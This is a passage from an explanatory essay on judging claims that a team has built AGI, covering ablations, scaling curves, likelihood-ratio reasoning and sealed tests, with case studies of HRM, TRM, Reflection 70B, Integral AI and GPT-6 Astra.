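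Nobody knows how much each company's model contributed, because Land didn't rerun the program with one of them removed. Each full run cost about $2,400. He estimates that removing text, pictures and code in turn would take at least three more runs, or about $7,200, and that repeating the complete system three times would add another $7,200, for a total of $14,400. That is a lot for one person who wants to publish a clever method, but a company asking investors to believe it has AGI could easily afford it.

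Other teams' figures suggest how much of a system's performance usually comes from its software and how much from the underlying model. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran the same software and prompts on several models.

| Model | Alone | With Imbue's software | Gain in points | Gain as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 27.4 | 1.8 |

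With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same software reached 95%. Changing the model while keeping the software moved the score by 61 points, more than twice the gain from adding the software to either model in the table. The software helped Kimi more if we compare multiples and Gemini more if we compare points, so a team should publish its scores with and without the software to let readers make both comparisons. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that 350 lines of code raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points and Opus 4.5's by 20 on the public puzzles. These are the companies' own measurements. A week after Land's official result, Symbolica also reported 85.28% with a newer model, Opus 4.6, though on the public set, which is easier to prepare for.

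Land wrote that the gap between his program and the best single model would probably narrow as models improved. He also says he has no evidence that the method works outside ARC-AGI-2 and the older version of the same puzzles. His program carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next.

### A good result with the wrong explanation

Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore, took the opposite route and trained a tiny network of its own. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system with 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with billions in large language models. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design inspired by the brain. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 examples and reported a score of 40.3% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, compared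 with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. They called HRM a potentially transformative advance towards "universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

The paper on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) became famous within weeks, and ARC Prize tested the model on hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on the original ARC-AGI benchmark and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The run on the original benchmark cost $148.50, so almost anyone could afford this kind of check.

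The hidden puzzles in the original benchmark are somewhat harder than the public ones, so HRM's drop from about 41% to 32% is less damaging than it sounds. If HRM had merely memorised the public set, its score could have fallen to 10% or less. The foundation considered 32% impressive for such a small model.

The explanation held up much less well than the score. The foundation's researchers replaced HRM's two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard design behind language models, and changed nothing else. The score came within about five points of the original. HRM also used more computing power than the transformer, which may account for part of that small difference.

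Feeding HRM's draft answer back into the model for revision mattered much more, though the paper had covered it less. Allowing one revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass.

Another ablation removed some of the training data. HRM had trained on demonstration examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which it would be tested. This was legitimate because it never saw the answers to the test grids. When the researchers removed the other 560 puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so HRM was learning each puzzle mostly from that puzzle's own examples.

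HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code number and can't attempt one whose number wasn't in its training data. It needs another round of training before it can try an unfamiliar puzzle, whereas a person can start immediately. If Sapient had claimed AGI, an examiner could have rejected the claim for this reason alone, without disputing HRM's scores.

### Smaller still

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, then simplified HRM in *Less is More* (2025). She kept the repeated refinement but replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) scored 45% on the original benchmark and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. This supports the foundation's diagnosis, because a simpler design without the planning hierarchy did better than HRM.

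She reported that TRM outscored most large language models with less than 0.01% of their parameters, but parameters are only one part of a resource budget. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a released copy of TRM and found that much of its performance came from answering each puzzle 1,000 times in altered forms and taking a vote, which added about 11 percentage points. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the original method also needed far more computing than the foundation's contest allows. An adapted version was trained beforehand for 48 hours on four H100 chips, which would cost $384 at $2 per chip per hour. After a short further round of training, it scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

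Progress since then has been uneven. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a simplified TRM scored 50.0% on the original benchmark, 5.4 points better than TRM, and 8.3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, half a point better. A related model with twice as many blocks and twice as much training has reached 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

These networks are good evidence that a small model can learn certain puzzles from few examples, which is relevant to the small teams' hope of achieving more with fewer resources. They provide almost no evidence of breadth. TRM can't read a sentence, so it would score close to zero on most of the ten-domain battery.

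### Reflection 70B and the missing model

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the small software company HyperWrite, released the language model Reflection 70B and called it the world's best open model. He said he had further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to notice and correct its own mistakes.

People who downloaded the model couldn't reproduce Shumer's scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than the Llama model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer blamed a fault in the upload and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, but not as well as he had claimed. Users then reported signs that the server was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself.

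In October his collaborator Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published an explanation. He denied that they had used Claude, said he could now reproduce most of the results, and acknowledged that a bug in the scoring code had inflated some of the mathematics scores.

Outsiders could reject the original claim without deciding whether this was fraud or carelessness, because the downloadable model failed to reach the published scores and they couldn't inspect the one that did better. If the team had asked one outsider to download the files and rerun the tests before the announcement, it would have found the problem in a day or two.

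### What an imminence claim owes

A team making an arrival claim should provide all eight kinds of evidence now, because the system is supposed to exist. A team that promises AGI in three years can't reasonably be expected to test a finished system. It should still commit to a definition now, so that everybody can tell at the deadline whether it kept the promise. It should also say how much money the promise depends on, since OpenCog's conditional date was impossible to score without a specified budget. Finally, it should provide evidence about the part of the problem it says it has solved.

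The most useful evidence is a working version of the component that the founder says existing systems lack. If she says she has added lasting memory, an examiner could teach the system twenty new facts on Monday, clear everything except the new component, and ask about the facts on Friday. An eloquent chatbot built on another company's model wouldn't support her claim, because she doesn't say that existing systems lack eloquence. The component should pass held-out tests, and removing it should make the system worse.

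She also needs a *scaling curve*, a record of how performance changes as the system gets more computing power or experience. Suppose her system fails 80% of held-out tasks after one day of training on one chip, 64% after four chip-days and 51% after sixteen. Each fourfold increase in training removes a fifth of the failures. If that trend continues, 64 chip-days should bring the failure rate to 41% and would cost about $3,100 at $2 per chip-hour.

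On the same curve, reducing failures to 10% would take a little over seven more fourfold increases, or about 408,000 chip-days, at a cost of nearly $20 million. The curve could flatten long before then. But an investor can see what they are paying for, and the founder can't call the work nearly finished when the rest would cost thousands of times more than everything so far.

*Dated interim predictions* stop her from choosing the curve afterwards. Before training the 64-chip-day system, she could tell the examiner that its failure rate will be between 38% and 44% by 31 March. A result of 50% would count against her method even if the system had improved. She should also predict something that a rival theory wouldn't, such as that learning the first tasks will improve the system's performance on the last ones. Keen's proposed sequence of eight Atari games would test such a prediction.

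### Working out how much the evidence should count

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update a probability, turn it into odds and multiply by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance if false)

Suppose a small company says that its system meets an agreed specification for AGI, and an examiner initially gives the claim a 0.1% chance of being true (all numbers here are illustrative). The company then posts an impressive video. A team with a real system would produce such a video 90% of the time, but a team without one could do so half the time by picking its best moments. The video is therefore 1.8 times as likely if the claim is true (0.9 ÷ 0.5), which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 0.18%.

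The system then passes a held-out test. A real one would pass 80% of the time, and a false one 1% of the time, so the ratio is 80. The odds become:

(0.001 ÷ 0.999) × 1.8 × 80 ≈ 0.144

That is a probability of about 13%. The claim is now worth a great deal more attention, and is still probably false.

The 1% has to cover every way a false claim could pass, including leaked questions, hidden human help and luck. If the true figure is 5%, the final probability is under 3%. The final probability also depends on the starting one. Someone who began at 1% would reach 59% on the original figures. People can therefore agree on how good the test was and still disagree about the claim afterwards.

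If the system passes a second test, the odds can be multiplied by 80 again only if the two tests could go wrong for unrelated reasons. In that case, the probability would rise from 12.6% to 92%. Suppose instead that nine in ten false passes happen because the team has obtained the examiner's question bank, and the second test comes from the same bank. A false system that passed the first test would then pass the second about 90% of the time. If a real system that passed the first would pass the second 95% of the time, the second pass multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.9, and the probability rises from 12.6% to 13.2%.

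More tests from that bank would barely help. A team with the stolen questions would never fail one, so even if a real system never failed one either, the probability couldn't rise above about 17%. The examiner should spend her money on a test with a different weakness. For example, another group could rebuild the system from the team's instructions and try it on tasks of its own. Suppose a real system would pass this test 80% of the time, and a false one that had passed the first test would pass it 4% of the time. The ratio is then 20, and passing raises the probability from 13% to 74%.

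The same caution applies to scores on public benchmarks, because ten high scores from one rented model may all reflect the same training data.

### When a team won't reveal its method

A small team may have good reasons for secrecy, especially if its claim is true. If its advantage is an idea that fits on a few pages, a larger rival could copy it within weeks and run it on far more computing power. The team might also worry about what other people would do with the method.

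A team is free to keep its work secret, and an examiner shouldn't treat a refusal to publish as proof of fraud, but without evidence nobody else has a reason to believe the team's claim. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of teams with a real system and 80% of teams without one would refuse any outside test. A refusal would then lower the probability that the team has a real system from 0.18% to about 0.07%. More importantly, the examiner would never get the evidence that could have raised it to 13%.

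The team can also accept tests that reveal little or nothing about the design. In *supervised remote access*, the examiner sends new tasks over a connection, the team's machine answers within a time limit, and an observer watches the room where the team works. This can show that the tasks were done, but it can't easily show who or what did them, as the testers of Reflection 70B discovered. A hidden specialist or another company's model could be producing the answers, and strict time limits rule out only the slower kinds of help. The team also sees the questions, so the examiner can't use them again.

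A *sealed test* is stricter. The team brings its system on a machine with no network connection, the examiner loads the tasks, and nobody touches the machine until the system finishes. The examiner then erases the questions before the team takes the machine home. Before the test, the team can also give the examiner a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the system's files that changes if they are altered. The examiner can recalculate the hash on the machine before each test to confirm, without reading the files, that they haven't changed.

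Small teams with new methods have an advantage in providing this evidence. A system that runs entirely on a gaming card is portable, and an examiner can disconnect it from the network and see how much hardware it uses. A team that relies on a rented model can't take this test because its system stops working without a network connection.

Passing a sealed test would be strong evidence of what the system can do on those tasks, but it wouldn't show why it can do them. The team could offer a second version with the new component switched off, but the examiner would have to trust the team's account of what it had removed. She also couldn't tell how much training the system had received, or whether somebody had prepared it for this kind of task. To find out, she would need to see the design, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, or have another group replicate it. HRM did fairly well on its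 hidden test, and only people who had the code could discover that its makers had misunderstood the system.

### Who could certify the result

The foundation behind ARC-AGI has the most developed procedure for verifying scores. It created the "ARC Prize Verified" label because companies had been announcing their own scores at product launches and even in early fundraising, according to ARC Prize (2025). Three outside academics review the testing policy but not individual results. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. The foundation takes donations from AI laboratories, which it discloses, and says they give donors no influence.

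A secretive small team would find ARC Prize's rules hard to meet. A commercial model can stay closed if its provider earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many customers has to build something that works beyond the benchmark. Anyone else has to publish the full solution, including the code needed to run it. The board then chooses which submissions to verify, and reimburses up to $2,500 for a new verified high score.

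This makes some sense, because an outsider can search published code for tricks, and the foundation has neither the staff nor enough hidden puzzles to test everyone. But the teams most worried about theft then have no way to get a verified score. They can post results on a second list, but most scores there are self-reported and the foundation can't confirm that they are genuine, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

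The policy also falls short of the eight requirements in one respect, because it relies on a single run instead of averaging several. It limits each run to $10,000, but all of the foundation's published ARC-AGI-3 runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more than that. A small team held to the limit could fairly ask why those runs exceeded it.

The foundation certifies scores on its own benchmarks, not AGI. Outside evaluators such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute could test more kinds of ability, but someone would still have to give them a specification. A university group could do the work for a small team if both sides agreed on the fee and the right to publish before the results were known. Otherwise the team might pay for five evaluations and announce only the best result.

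The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 was the nearest thing to an official certifier of AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, the company would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had reasons to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had reasons to object, so both would have wanted judges the other couldn't control. The announcement didn't include the judges' names or the definition they would apply.

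The arrangement seems to have lasted six months. In a joint statement in February 2026, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. The April amendment cut the link between the payments and technological progress, and the payments now continue through 2030 up to a fixed total. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause is dead. That is the natural reading, although the announcement doesn't explicitly confirm that the panel was abolished, and the companies haven't published the contract.

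The panel served a purpose while two companies stood to gain from opposite verdicts. A small team could create similar opposing interests by letting an investor withhold part of its funding until an examiner acceptable to both sides has run the agreed test. The examiner's certificate should list the specification, the system version and the date, because a later version would need a new test.

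## Two claims put through the assessment

The Tokyo company Integral AI announced the "first AGI-capable model" in December 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia made similar claims about GPT-6 Astra. An examiner can assess both claims in the same four steps: complete the definition, compare the claim with a roadmap, check the evidence, and give a verdict that states what would change it.

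### Integral AI's three criteria

Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, two former Google researchers, founded Integral AI in 2021. The company listed three requirements for AGI in its press release, whereas many people who announce AGI don't define it.

| Criterion | Measurable as stated? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous skill learning: the system teaches itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human intervention | Partly | How many skills, how varied, how well and how soon |
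| Safe and reliable mastery: it learns "without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects" | No | Which side effects count, and what accident rate is acceptable |
| Energy efficiency: learning a skill takes no more energy in total than a person would use | Mostly | Whether to count the person's brain or whole body, and whether earlier training counts |

An examiner can test skill learning by choosing the skill herself. She could bring a sewing machine the company has never seen, check that nobody has loaded recordings of people using it, and watch the robot learn to thread it. But she would have to decide how well the robot must thread the machine and how many other skills it must learn.

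Nobody could meet the safety criterion as worded, because every learner causes some unintended effects, such as a spilled cup. The trade blog RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) repeats Tarifi's example that a robot learning to cook shouldn't burn down the kitchen, so he probably means serious accidents. The examiner would then have to set an acceptable accident rate. She would need about 3,000 learning sessions without a serious accident to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 ends in one. Sessions in a simulation wouldn't count, because no real accident can happen there.

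The energy criterion is the only one with a threshold. ARC Prize assumes that a brain runs on 20 watts, so someone who practises for ten hours uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours of brain energy. A robot and computer that together draw one kilowatt would have 12 minutes to learn the same skill, or an hour if the examiner counts the person's whole body at roughly 100 watts. Earlier learning is harder to account for. Counting only the energy used to learn the new skill would favour whichever had learned more beforehand. A 20-year-old's brain has used about 3,500 kilowatt-hours since birth, and a model may have had months of training before measurement began.

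None of the criteria requires much breadth. A robot that taught itself to stack boxes and stir soup, safely and efficiently, would arguably meet all three, but few people would call it generally intelligent. The examiner has to add a list of domains for the criteria to define AGI in roughly the usual sense.

In the company's favour, it doesn't seem to have invented the criteria to fit its results. In August 2025, on *What Comes After AGI?*, an episode of the podcast *AI and the Future of Work*, Tarifi was already discussing AI that learns new skills by itself and needs no more energy or data than people do.

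### What Integral AI has shown

Integral AI wrote that robots had acquired new skills in real-world environments without human supervision. It didn't name the skills, give any scores or identify an outside tester.

RoboHorizon describes two other demonstrations. In one, the model learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious. Tarifi said that the model started with no knowledge of Sokoban and worked out the rules and a professional-level strategy by interacting with the game.

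*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that also learned to plan ahead in Sokoban, through standard reinforcement learning. On harder levels it paced around, which gave it more computing time to find a solution. Without more detail, Integral AI's result is hard to tell apart from that of this game-playing network. The company could distinguish it by showing that its model learned from far fewer moves, or that the same model then learned something unrelated, but it has published evidence of neither.

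The other demonstration was a project for Honda's research arm, in which the model planned logistics across real software systems. RoboHorizon compares the planning to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but gives no result and quotes nobody from Honda. Three months later, the company was holding "initial discussions" with several manufacturers, including Honda, according to Lee in *Ex-Google AI researcher launches robotics startup 'Integral AI' in Tokyo*. Those talks were about manufacturing, so Honda's research arm could have run an earlier project separately. Still, a short statement from Honda would be better evidence than the comparison with AlphaGo.

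No outsider is known to have tested the model. RoboHorizon noted that independent researchers hadn't verified the results, which came from a closed test environment. TecnoAndroid's *AGI a Tokyo* reported that the company had published no detailed data or peer-reviewed papers that would allow independent evaluation. No technical paper on the model is known to have appeared since.

### The company's own next step

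In March 2026 Tarifi told Lee that the next step was for a robot to teach itself to carry out a person's instruction, such as "make a coffee". This resembles Wozniak's coffee task, which is well short of the most advanced milestone on the 2009 capability map. It is also roughly what the company's skill-learning criterion requires, so the company was describing a plain example of meeting that criterion as future work three months after announcing that its model had passed.

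Lee also reports that the company has worked with the car-parts maker Denso since 2021 to help robots learn new skills from demonstrations. Demonstrations are human help, so this work wouldn't satisfy the criterion either. Tarifi may have meant only that taking instructions in ordinary language was new, and a laboratory's research can be well ahead of what it sells to factories. But an examiner can't credit research that nobody outside the company has seen.

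The company's earlier statements don't allow a proper calculation of the speed-up it would need. In *Dr. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI*, an interview published in December 2024, Tarifi said, "We now have all the ingredients for AGI" (Socrates, 2024; Socrates is Danaylov's pen name). The company had planned to launch Genesis, its platform for robots, in 2025, but by March 2026 the launch was due later that year. A delay of a year or so is ordinary in software and is only weak evidence about whether the method works, but it does suggest that putting the ingredients together took more work than the company expected.

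### The founders' case

Tarifi holds a doctorate in AI, with a dissertation on brain-inspired theories of intelligence, and he started Google's first generative AI team in 2013, years before most of the industry took an interest. According to Acronym's *Q&A*, he left after nine years because of what he called "organizational inertia" and because Google was not then working on the robotics he thought AGI needed. He knows how large laboratories build their models, so he can't easily be dismissed as an uninformed outsider.

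He also objects to the usual tests. According to Danaylov, Tarifi's model compresses what it learns into a small number of general concepts and works out the details again when it needs them, "instead of cramming benchmarks". It plans, acts, collects its own training data from the results, and consolidates its memories, which he compares to dreaming. It is supposed to keep updating itself without forgetting older skills. If this works, the company has solved one of the problems Keen's researchers are stuck on. A test of stored facts would not measure this ability.

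This is a good reason not to judge the model by its score on the ten-domain battery. It doesn't justify having no test scores at all, because other tests measure learning directly. The public ARC-AGI-3 games need no language or factual knowledge. Keen's proposed sequence of Atari games would test whether the model remembers old skills while it learns new ones. Tarifi could also let a stranger choose what the robot learns next.

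He has a reasonable answer to doubts about the budget. The company was seeking about $10 million in March 2026. He told Lee this was enough to develop an algorithm, though not to compete with the spending of big technology companies. Danaylov put it more strongly, saying that people who can't afford the existing approach have "no other option but to invent a new one". That explains why a small company would look for a new method, but it doesn't make it more likely that the company has found one.

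On the published evidence, Integral AI has not shown that its model meets even the company's own three criteria. Nobody has refuted the claim, since outsiders have had nothing to test. An outside examiner could test it in a week in a rented workshop. She would choose five unrelated physical skills, give the robot a day to learn each one without demonstrations, put a power meter on all the equipment and log every accident. Then she would test the first skill again. Success would be a remarkable advance in robotics and would, on a fair reading, meet the skill-learning and energy criteria, although five sessions are far too few to establish safety. To support a claim of AGI, the same model would also have to learn things that don't involve handling objects, such as how to read a contract or comfort a nervous customer.

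### What people said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that people might one day date AGI's creation to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He left users to decide whether it qualified, but ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He was more direct in an interview that AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

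Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the claim without the hedge, writing on X that "AGI has arrived". He had already told Lex Fridman in March, six months before Astra's release, that AI had achieved AGI. Both statements can be true only if he changed his definition in between or was announcing the same arrival twice. TechSpot (2026) thought he sounded both times as if he was trying to sell more chips.

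Huang has a large financial interest in the claim. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and Huang promised another 400,000 Nvidia chips in the same post that announced AGI. OpenAI's official account listed Astra's benchmark results but didn't use the term. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found the market indifferent. Investors had little reason to react to the label because it contained no new information about profits.

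### Completing the definition for Astra

AGI Society published a comparison on 10 September and noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. But The Next Web reports that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, "systems generally smarter than humans". That wording differs from the charter's economic definition, and Information Age treats the two as separate OpenAI definitions. Even if Brockman had one of them in mind, neither has a pass mark. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than, at what, and with what tools.

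An examiner therefore has to fill the gaps with two definitions, one lenient and one strict. A lenient but reasonable definition is Competent AGI on the Levels grid, limited to computer work. It requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most such tasks. A strict definition requires it to perform at least as well as the median adult in every one of ten abilities, including lasting memory.

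Astra may well meet the lenient definition. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (professional work) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (business workflows that involve several programs). But these are percentages of tasks completed, and the definition requires a comparison with skilled people. Astra's AutomationBench score would put it well ahead of office workers if they typically complete 30% of the workflows, but far behind if they complete 80%.

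The strict definition is harder to meet. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that it has lasting memory, and analysts at the research firm Forrester, who accept that Astra is AGI, write that "the learning dies with the run". Astra probably fails unless the examiner counts notes kept outside the model as memory.

### Tests passed, and tests nobody ran

AGI Society assessed Astra against a long list of tests proposed by researchers, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the coffee task and the employment test. Astra's clearest pass was on ARC-AGI-3. For the imitation game, which tests for humanlike conversation, the society found only results from earlier GPT models. The same was true of the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. Other proposed dimensions of intelligence had no direct test of Astra.

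Several results reported by Live Science suggest that a new model can't always do everything its predecessor could. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer service, scientific programming, reasoning over long documents and a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Its overall score was the same as Sol's. Live Science presents these findings as contradicting OpenAI's results, but the two sets of tests cover different tasks, so both can be right. If they are, Astra is much better than Sol at some things and slightly worse at others. An examiner therefore can't use Sol's results where Astra's are missing.

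OpenAI also reported Astra's rate of made-up answers inconsistently. After the launch it changed the published figure from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back, according to two Stanford researchers cited by Live Science. On Artificial Analysis's own test, Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. The difference between 4.2% and 51% presumably reflects different questions and ways of counting, so neither number is much use without knowing how the test was done. Both measurements show an improvement on Sol.

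The proposed Navier–Stokes solution is weaker evidence than its timing suggested, because Astra only formalised and verified another model's proof. AGI Society describes that proof as still awaiting independent scrutiny. An examiner can give Astra some credit for formalising it, which is close to the Marcus–Brundage task of converting proofs into a form that software can check, although that task concerns published mathematics.

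OpenAI's roadmap also counts against the strongest versions of the claim. Its target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, 18 months after Brockman's briefing, but a system "generally smarter than humans" should already be able to do AI research. The target doesn't count against the claim if the standard is the median adult, who can't do AI research either. Integral AI's next step is harder to reconcile with its own claim, because its definition includes learning a task like making coffee.

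### Replies to the claim, and a case for it

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question by "corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus was right that Huang gave no definition. Huang's post also contained little evidence beyond the size of the training run, but plenty of evidence about Astra was available elsewhere, and Marcus's reply doesn't refute it.

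Marcus's older essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, deals with evidence more directly. It cites studies in which models failed after minor changes to a problem, and others in which they could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. Those studies date from 2023 to 2025, so somebody would have to repeat them on Astra. The essay also cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is weaker evidence about the model's ability because productivity also depends on how quickly companies learn to use AI.

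Forrester's analysts complain that Marcus switched to a harder standard. They point out that he helped write the ten-domain definition but answered Huang with his ten tasks, several of which seem closer to superintelligence. Their criticism is fair for the tasks that require prize-winning work. Grading Astra on the ten-domain battery would solve this problem, because the battery doesn't require work at that level.

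ARC Prize, which ran the test that much of the claim depends on, declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet, according to The Next Web. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute the claim under the strict definition if it revealed a missing ability, but under the lenient definition Astra could fail a few such tasks and still be Competent AGI.

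Forrester makes the most careful public case for accepting the claim, because its analysts wrote down their criteria in August 2025, a year before the release. They defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. They expected it to arrive in four stages, the first between 2026 and 2030. In their view, Astra has just reached this first stage, "competent AGI". It builds tools, learns within a single session, and collaborates to a limited extent.

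Forrester published its criteria beforehand, as an examiner would want, and this gives its verdict more weight than Huang's. But software at its first stage of AGI works "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with the analysts' own requirement that AGI should act autonomously across domains. A good tax program with a built-in assistant might almost qualify. The analysts have shown that Astra meets their description of the first stage, but they have stretched "AGI" to include software that need not be general.

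They also confuse two of ARC Prize's set-ups. They write that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and wrote its own software libraries during play. ARC Prize observed the libraries in a different test from the one that produced that score, using a harness called PRO-LONG that let the model run code. The tools Astra built there included a maze solver, which it later extended to handle guards and moving patrols.

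Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. It is plausible but unproven that Astra meets the lenient definition, competent AGI on computer work, and it probably doesn't meet the strict one. Brockman's suggestion that people will look back on this model as the first AGI can't be tested yet. Comparing one fixed version of Astra with skilled adults on a broad sample of computer tasks could settle whether it meets the lenient definition. To meet the strict one, it would also have to learn things and still be able to use them days later. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, needs its own test of everything that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't cover.

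### Side by side

The first eight rows of the table use the requirements for evidence, and the last two cover resources and interests.

| Criterion | Integral AI, December 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and threshold fixed beforehand | Three criteria of its own; a threshold only for energy | None from Huang; sources disagree about Brockman, and no threshold |
| Held-out tests run by outsiders | None known | ARC-AGI-3, run by ARC Prize, plus tests by Artificial Analysis |
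| One unchanged system | Not clear whether one model did all the demonstrations | One model on ARC-AGI-3, in several set-ups; another produced the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Breadth beyond the team's chosen tasks | Sokoban, logistics and unnamed robot skills, all chosen by the company | Wide for computer work; lasting memory and physical tasks largely untested |
| Resources and human help disclosed | Neither | Costs of ARC Prize's runs; only the rough scale of training |
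| Ablations against a simple baseline | None published | Results with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort |
| Repeated runs, with failures reported | None published | One ARC-AGI-3 run per setting; outsiders reported declines on other tests |
| Independent replication | None known | Customers can repeat the tests, but can't rebuild the model |
| Resources | 15 people and about $5.5 million raised by March 2026 | More than 100,000 chips in the training run |
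| Who gains from acceptance | The company, which was seeking $10 million | OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, and Nvidia, its investor and supplier |

The two claims differ most in outside testing and published scores. Anyone can pay for access to Astra and test what OpenAI says about it, but they have to wait for Genesis to test Integral AI's claim. The companies' resources also differ greatly. At $2 per chip per hour, $5.5 million would rent 100,000 chips for little more than a day.

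The two claims are more alike on the definition, since nobody outside either company agreed beforehand what result would count as AGI. Integral AI did better because it at least published criteria, which an examiner could turn into a test with a few additions. OpenAI has many scores, but neither Brockman nor Huang has said which of them would have shown that Astra was not AGI.

Judging each system by the other's definition shows how much the definitions matter. Astra almost certainly fails Integral AI's energy criterion. Its best ARC-AGI-3 run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize values the energy used by a player's brain at less than a tenth of a cent. Even if electricity made up only 1% of Astra's cost, it used about 5,000 times as much energy as the brain. Integral AI's model has no published results on any of the computer tasks used to support the claim about Astra.

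### Whether small teams face a stricter standard

Some of the rules do favour large companies. Under ARC Prize's policy, a company like Integral AI would have to give away its method to get the verified label that OpenAI can get for a closed model.

In public debate, however, the large laboratory faced more scrutiny. Within a week of Astra's release, professors, a benchmark foundation and a scientific society had examined the claim. Integral AI's announcement attracted some articles and a friendly interview, but no known test. A small team is more likely to be ignored than to be examined unusually strictly, and if its claim is true, being ignored harms it more than strict examination would.

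A low prior (the probability before anyone sees the new evidence) justifies asking the small team for more evidence, but the final standard of belief is the same for both claims. Suppose an examiner believes a claim once it's more likely than not. If she starts at 1%, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 100. If she starts at 0.1%, she needs about 1,000, which is roughly one more piece of good evidence with a ratio of 10.

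A low prior doesn't justify a higher pass mark, harder questions or less credit for the same success. The examiner also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If she starts Integral AI at 0.1% because it has published no scores, she can't lower the figure again for that reason. Similarly, if she starts Astra at 1% because of its benchmark results, she can't use them again to adjust the figure.

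The same pass can even be stronger evidence when it comes from a small team. In an invented example, a genuine AGI would pass a new puzzle benchmark 80% of the time. A large laboratory can generate millions of practice puzzles in a similar style, so its system might pass 10% of the time without being AGI. A small team can't afford that practice, so its false pass rate might be 1%. The likelihood ratios are then 8 for the laboratory and 80 for the team. If the probability of AGI before the test was 1% for the laboratory and 0.1% for the team, a pass raises both to about 7%. A team that rents a large laboratory's model loses this advantage, because the model has already had the practice. But a team that really did train its own system on a small budget can cite that budget in support of its claim, provided that somebody tests the system.

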